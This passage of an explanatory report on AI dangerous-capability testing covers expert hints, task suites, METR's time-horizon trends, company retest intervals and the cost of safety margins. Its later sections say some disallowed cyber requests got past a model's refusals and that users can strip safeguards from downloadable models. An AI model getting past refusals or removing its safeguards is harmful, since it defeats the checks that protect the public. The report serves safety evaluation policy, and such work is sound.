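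Expert hints help with that problem by getting a model past the step where it is stuck. Suppose an attack has three hard steps, and the model has a 20% chance at each. It will complete the attack 0.8% of the time, and testers who run it 100 times will have a 45% chance of seeing no success. If an expert supplies two of the steps, the model will succeed on one attempt in five, so the testers will soon learn that it faces three unlikely steps and not an impossible one. They have to word the hints carefully, since a hint that also gives away the next step makes the model look closer to success than it is. The hinted test also resembles a real threat, an attacker with some skill who uses the model for the rest.

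Adding tasks helps more than repeating them, because repeated runs of a task usually give the same result. METR estimates that measuring a 99% success rate would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of similar length. Similarly, if a model fails all 300, testers can be 95% confident that it can do fewer than about 1% of such tasks. They also have to confirm that each task is solvable, because every model will fail a broken one.

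A failure is also more convincing if the model still fails after testers fine-tune it on the dangerous task. Goemans and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks and having independent reviewers read the records of individual runs. After release, testers should watch public leaderboards and developer forums for new methods people use on similar models. Some attackers will keep their methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues would also set the danger threshold low enough that a modest unseen improvement would not make a model below it dangerous.

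Testers should start building a harder test before a model passes the current one. Zero Energy took five months to build. At the newer rate, horizons grow 2.6-fold in that time, so a test with tasks only twice as long as today's horizon would be out of date by the time it was ready. METR aims for tasks that models may be able to do in one or two years, which at the current rate are about 10 to 100 times as long as today's horizon.

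METR has struggled to keep its task suite hard enough to measure new models. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to a February 2026 progress report that describes a larger suite (METR, 2026). By 20 March the larger suite was already saturating, and on 8 May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Retesting the same model at set intervals is the most direct way to catch gains from better software. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, so a developer could realistically repeat a full set every quarter but not every week. A new harness or a higher spending limit should also trigger a retest, at least on the tasks that the model came closest to completing.

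### What company frameworks require

The first company policies set fixed intervals for retesting. Anthropic's September 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also called for early-warning tests that would leave a margin for progress between rounds. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months.

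If a failed result is trusted for a fixed number of months, models can change more in that time as progress speeds up. In six months, time horizons grow 1.8-fold at the older doubling time and 3.2-fold at the newer one. For a task 32 times as long as the horizon, a 3.2-fold rise raises the chance of success from 3–6% to 9–14%. A rule based on doublings, such as retesting whenever the horizon in that field has doubled, would automatically shorten the interval when progress speeds up.

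OpenAI's 2025 framework handles the margin differently, by treating each test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic added safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI for ChatGPT agent, before either had clearly crossed a capability threshold.

These decisions create a margin of unstated size, so outsiders can't tell how close to the threshold a model must come before the company acts, or compare the margins of two companies. A published expiry date for each failed test, with the calculation behind it, would let outsiders check whether the company was right.

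### The cost of wide margins

A developer with wide margins will put safeguards on some models that don't need them. Safeguards cost money, delay releases and block harmless requests, including some from the security staff and biologists who defend against the threats the safeguards are meant to prevent. If this continues for years and the danger never appears, staff may also stop taking the warnings seriously.

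Whether a margin is too wide depends on how the cost of adding unneeded safeguards compares with the cost of omitting needed ones. Suppose safeguards for one model cost $20 million. Suppose also that if the model can do the dangerous task, releasing it without safeguards causes $1 billion of harm on average, and safeguards prevent 80% of that.

| | Model is harmless | Model is capable |
|---|---|---|
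| With safeguards | $20 million | $20 million, plus $200 million of remaining harm |
| Without safeguards | Nothing | $1 billion |

Safeguards cost $20 million whether or not the model is capable and save $800 million if it is, so they are worth adding if the chance that it is capable exceeds 20/800, or 2.5%. Since models mostly either can or can't do a given task, the success rates in the first table roughly estimate that chance. With these costs, a developer should add safeguards if the dangerous task is 8 or 32 times as long as the model's horizon, but can wait if it is 128 times as long.

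If the average harm were only $100 million, the break-even chance would be 25%, and the developer could wait in all three cases. The objection to wide margins is therefore sound for moderate harms, but much weaker for the severe harms that OpenAI's framework covers, which start at hundreds of billions of dollars. A capable model with even a 0.5% chance of causing $200 billion of damage would cause $1 billion of harm on average.

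A false alarm also often does less harm than it first appears to. If a model is one or two doublings below the threshold, its successor will probably need the safeguards within months, so the developer has mostly just added them early. The developer can also phase them in. Stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring cause users little trouble, so it could add those while its models are still well below the threshold, and keep the strictest refusals for models near it. This argument doesn't apply to a danger many doublings away, where the safeguards would be unnecessary for years.

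### Relying on safeguards instead

A developer can also argue that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do the task, rather than relying on the model's failure. OpenAI did this when it released Astra. For a task that models are likely to manage within a few months, this is a better use of effort than building a stronger test, since a failure on that test would support the safety argument for only a little longer.

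Safeguards also fail and go out of date. Some disallowed cyber requests got past Astra's refusals in OpenAI's own tests, and attackers keep looking for new prompts, so a developer has to retest its safeguards as often as it retests the model's abilities. It can usually strengthen a filter on its own servers after finding a flaw, but it can't make a released model less able once people have learned to run it better.

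A developer loses that option when it publishes a model for anyone to download, because users can remove its safeguards. A failure that justifies six months of use on a company's servers, with a retest at the end, would not justify publishing the same model.
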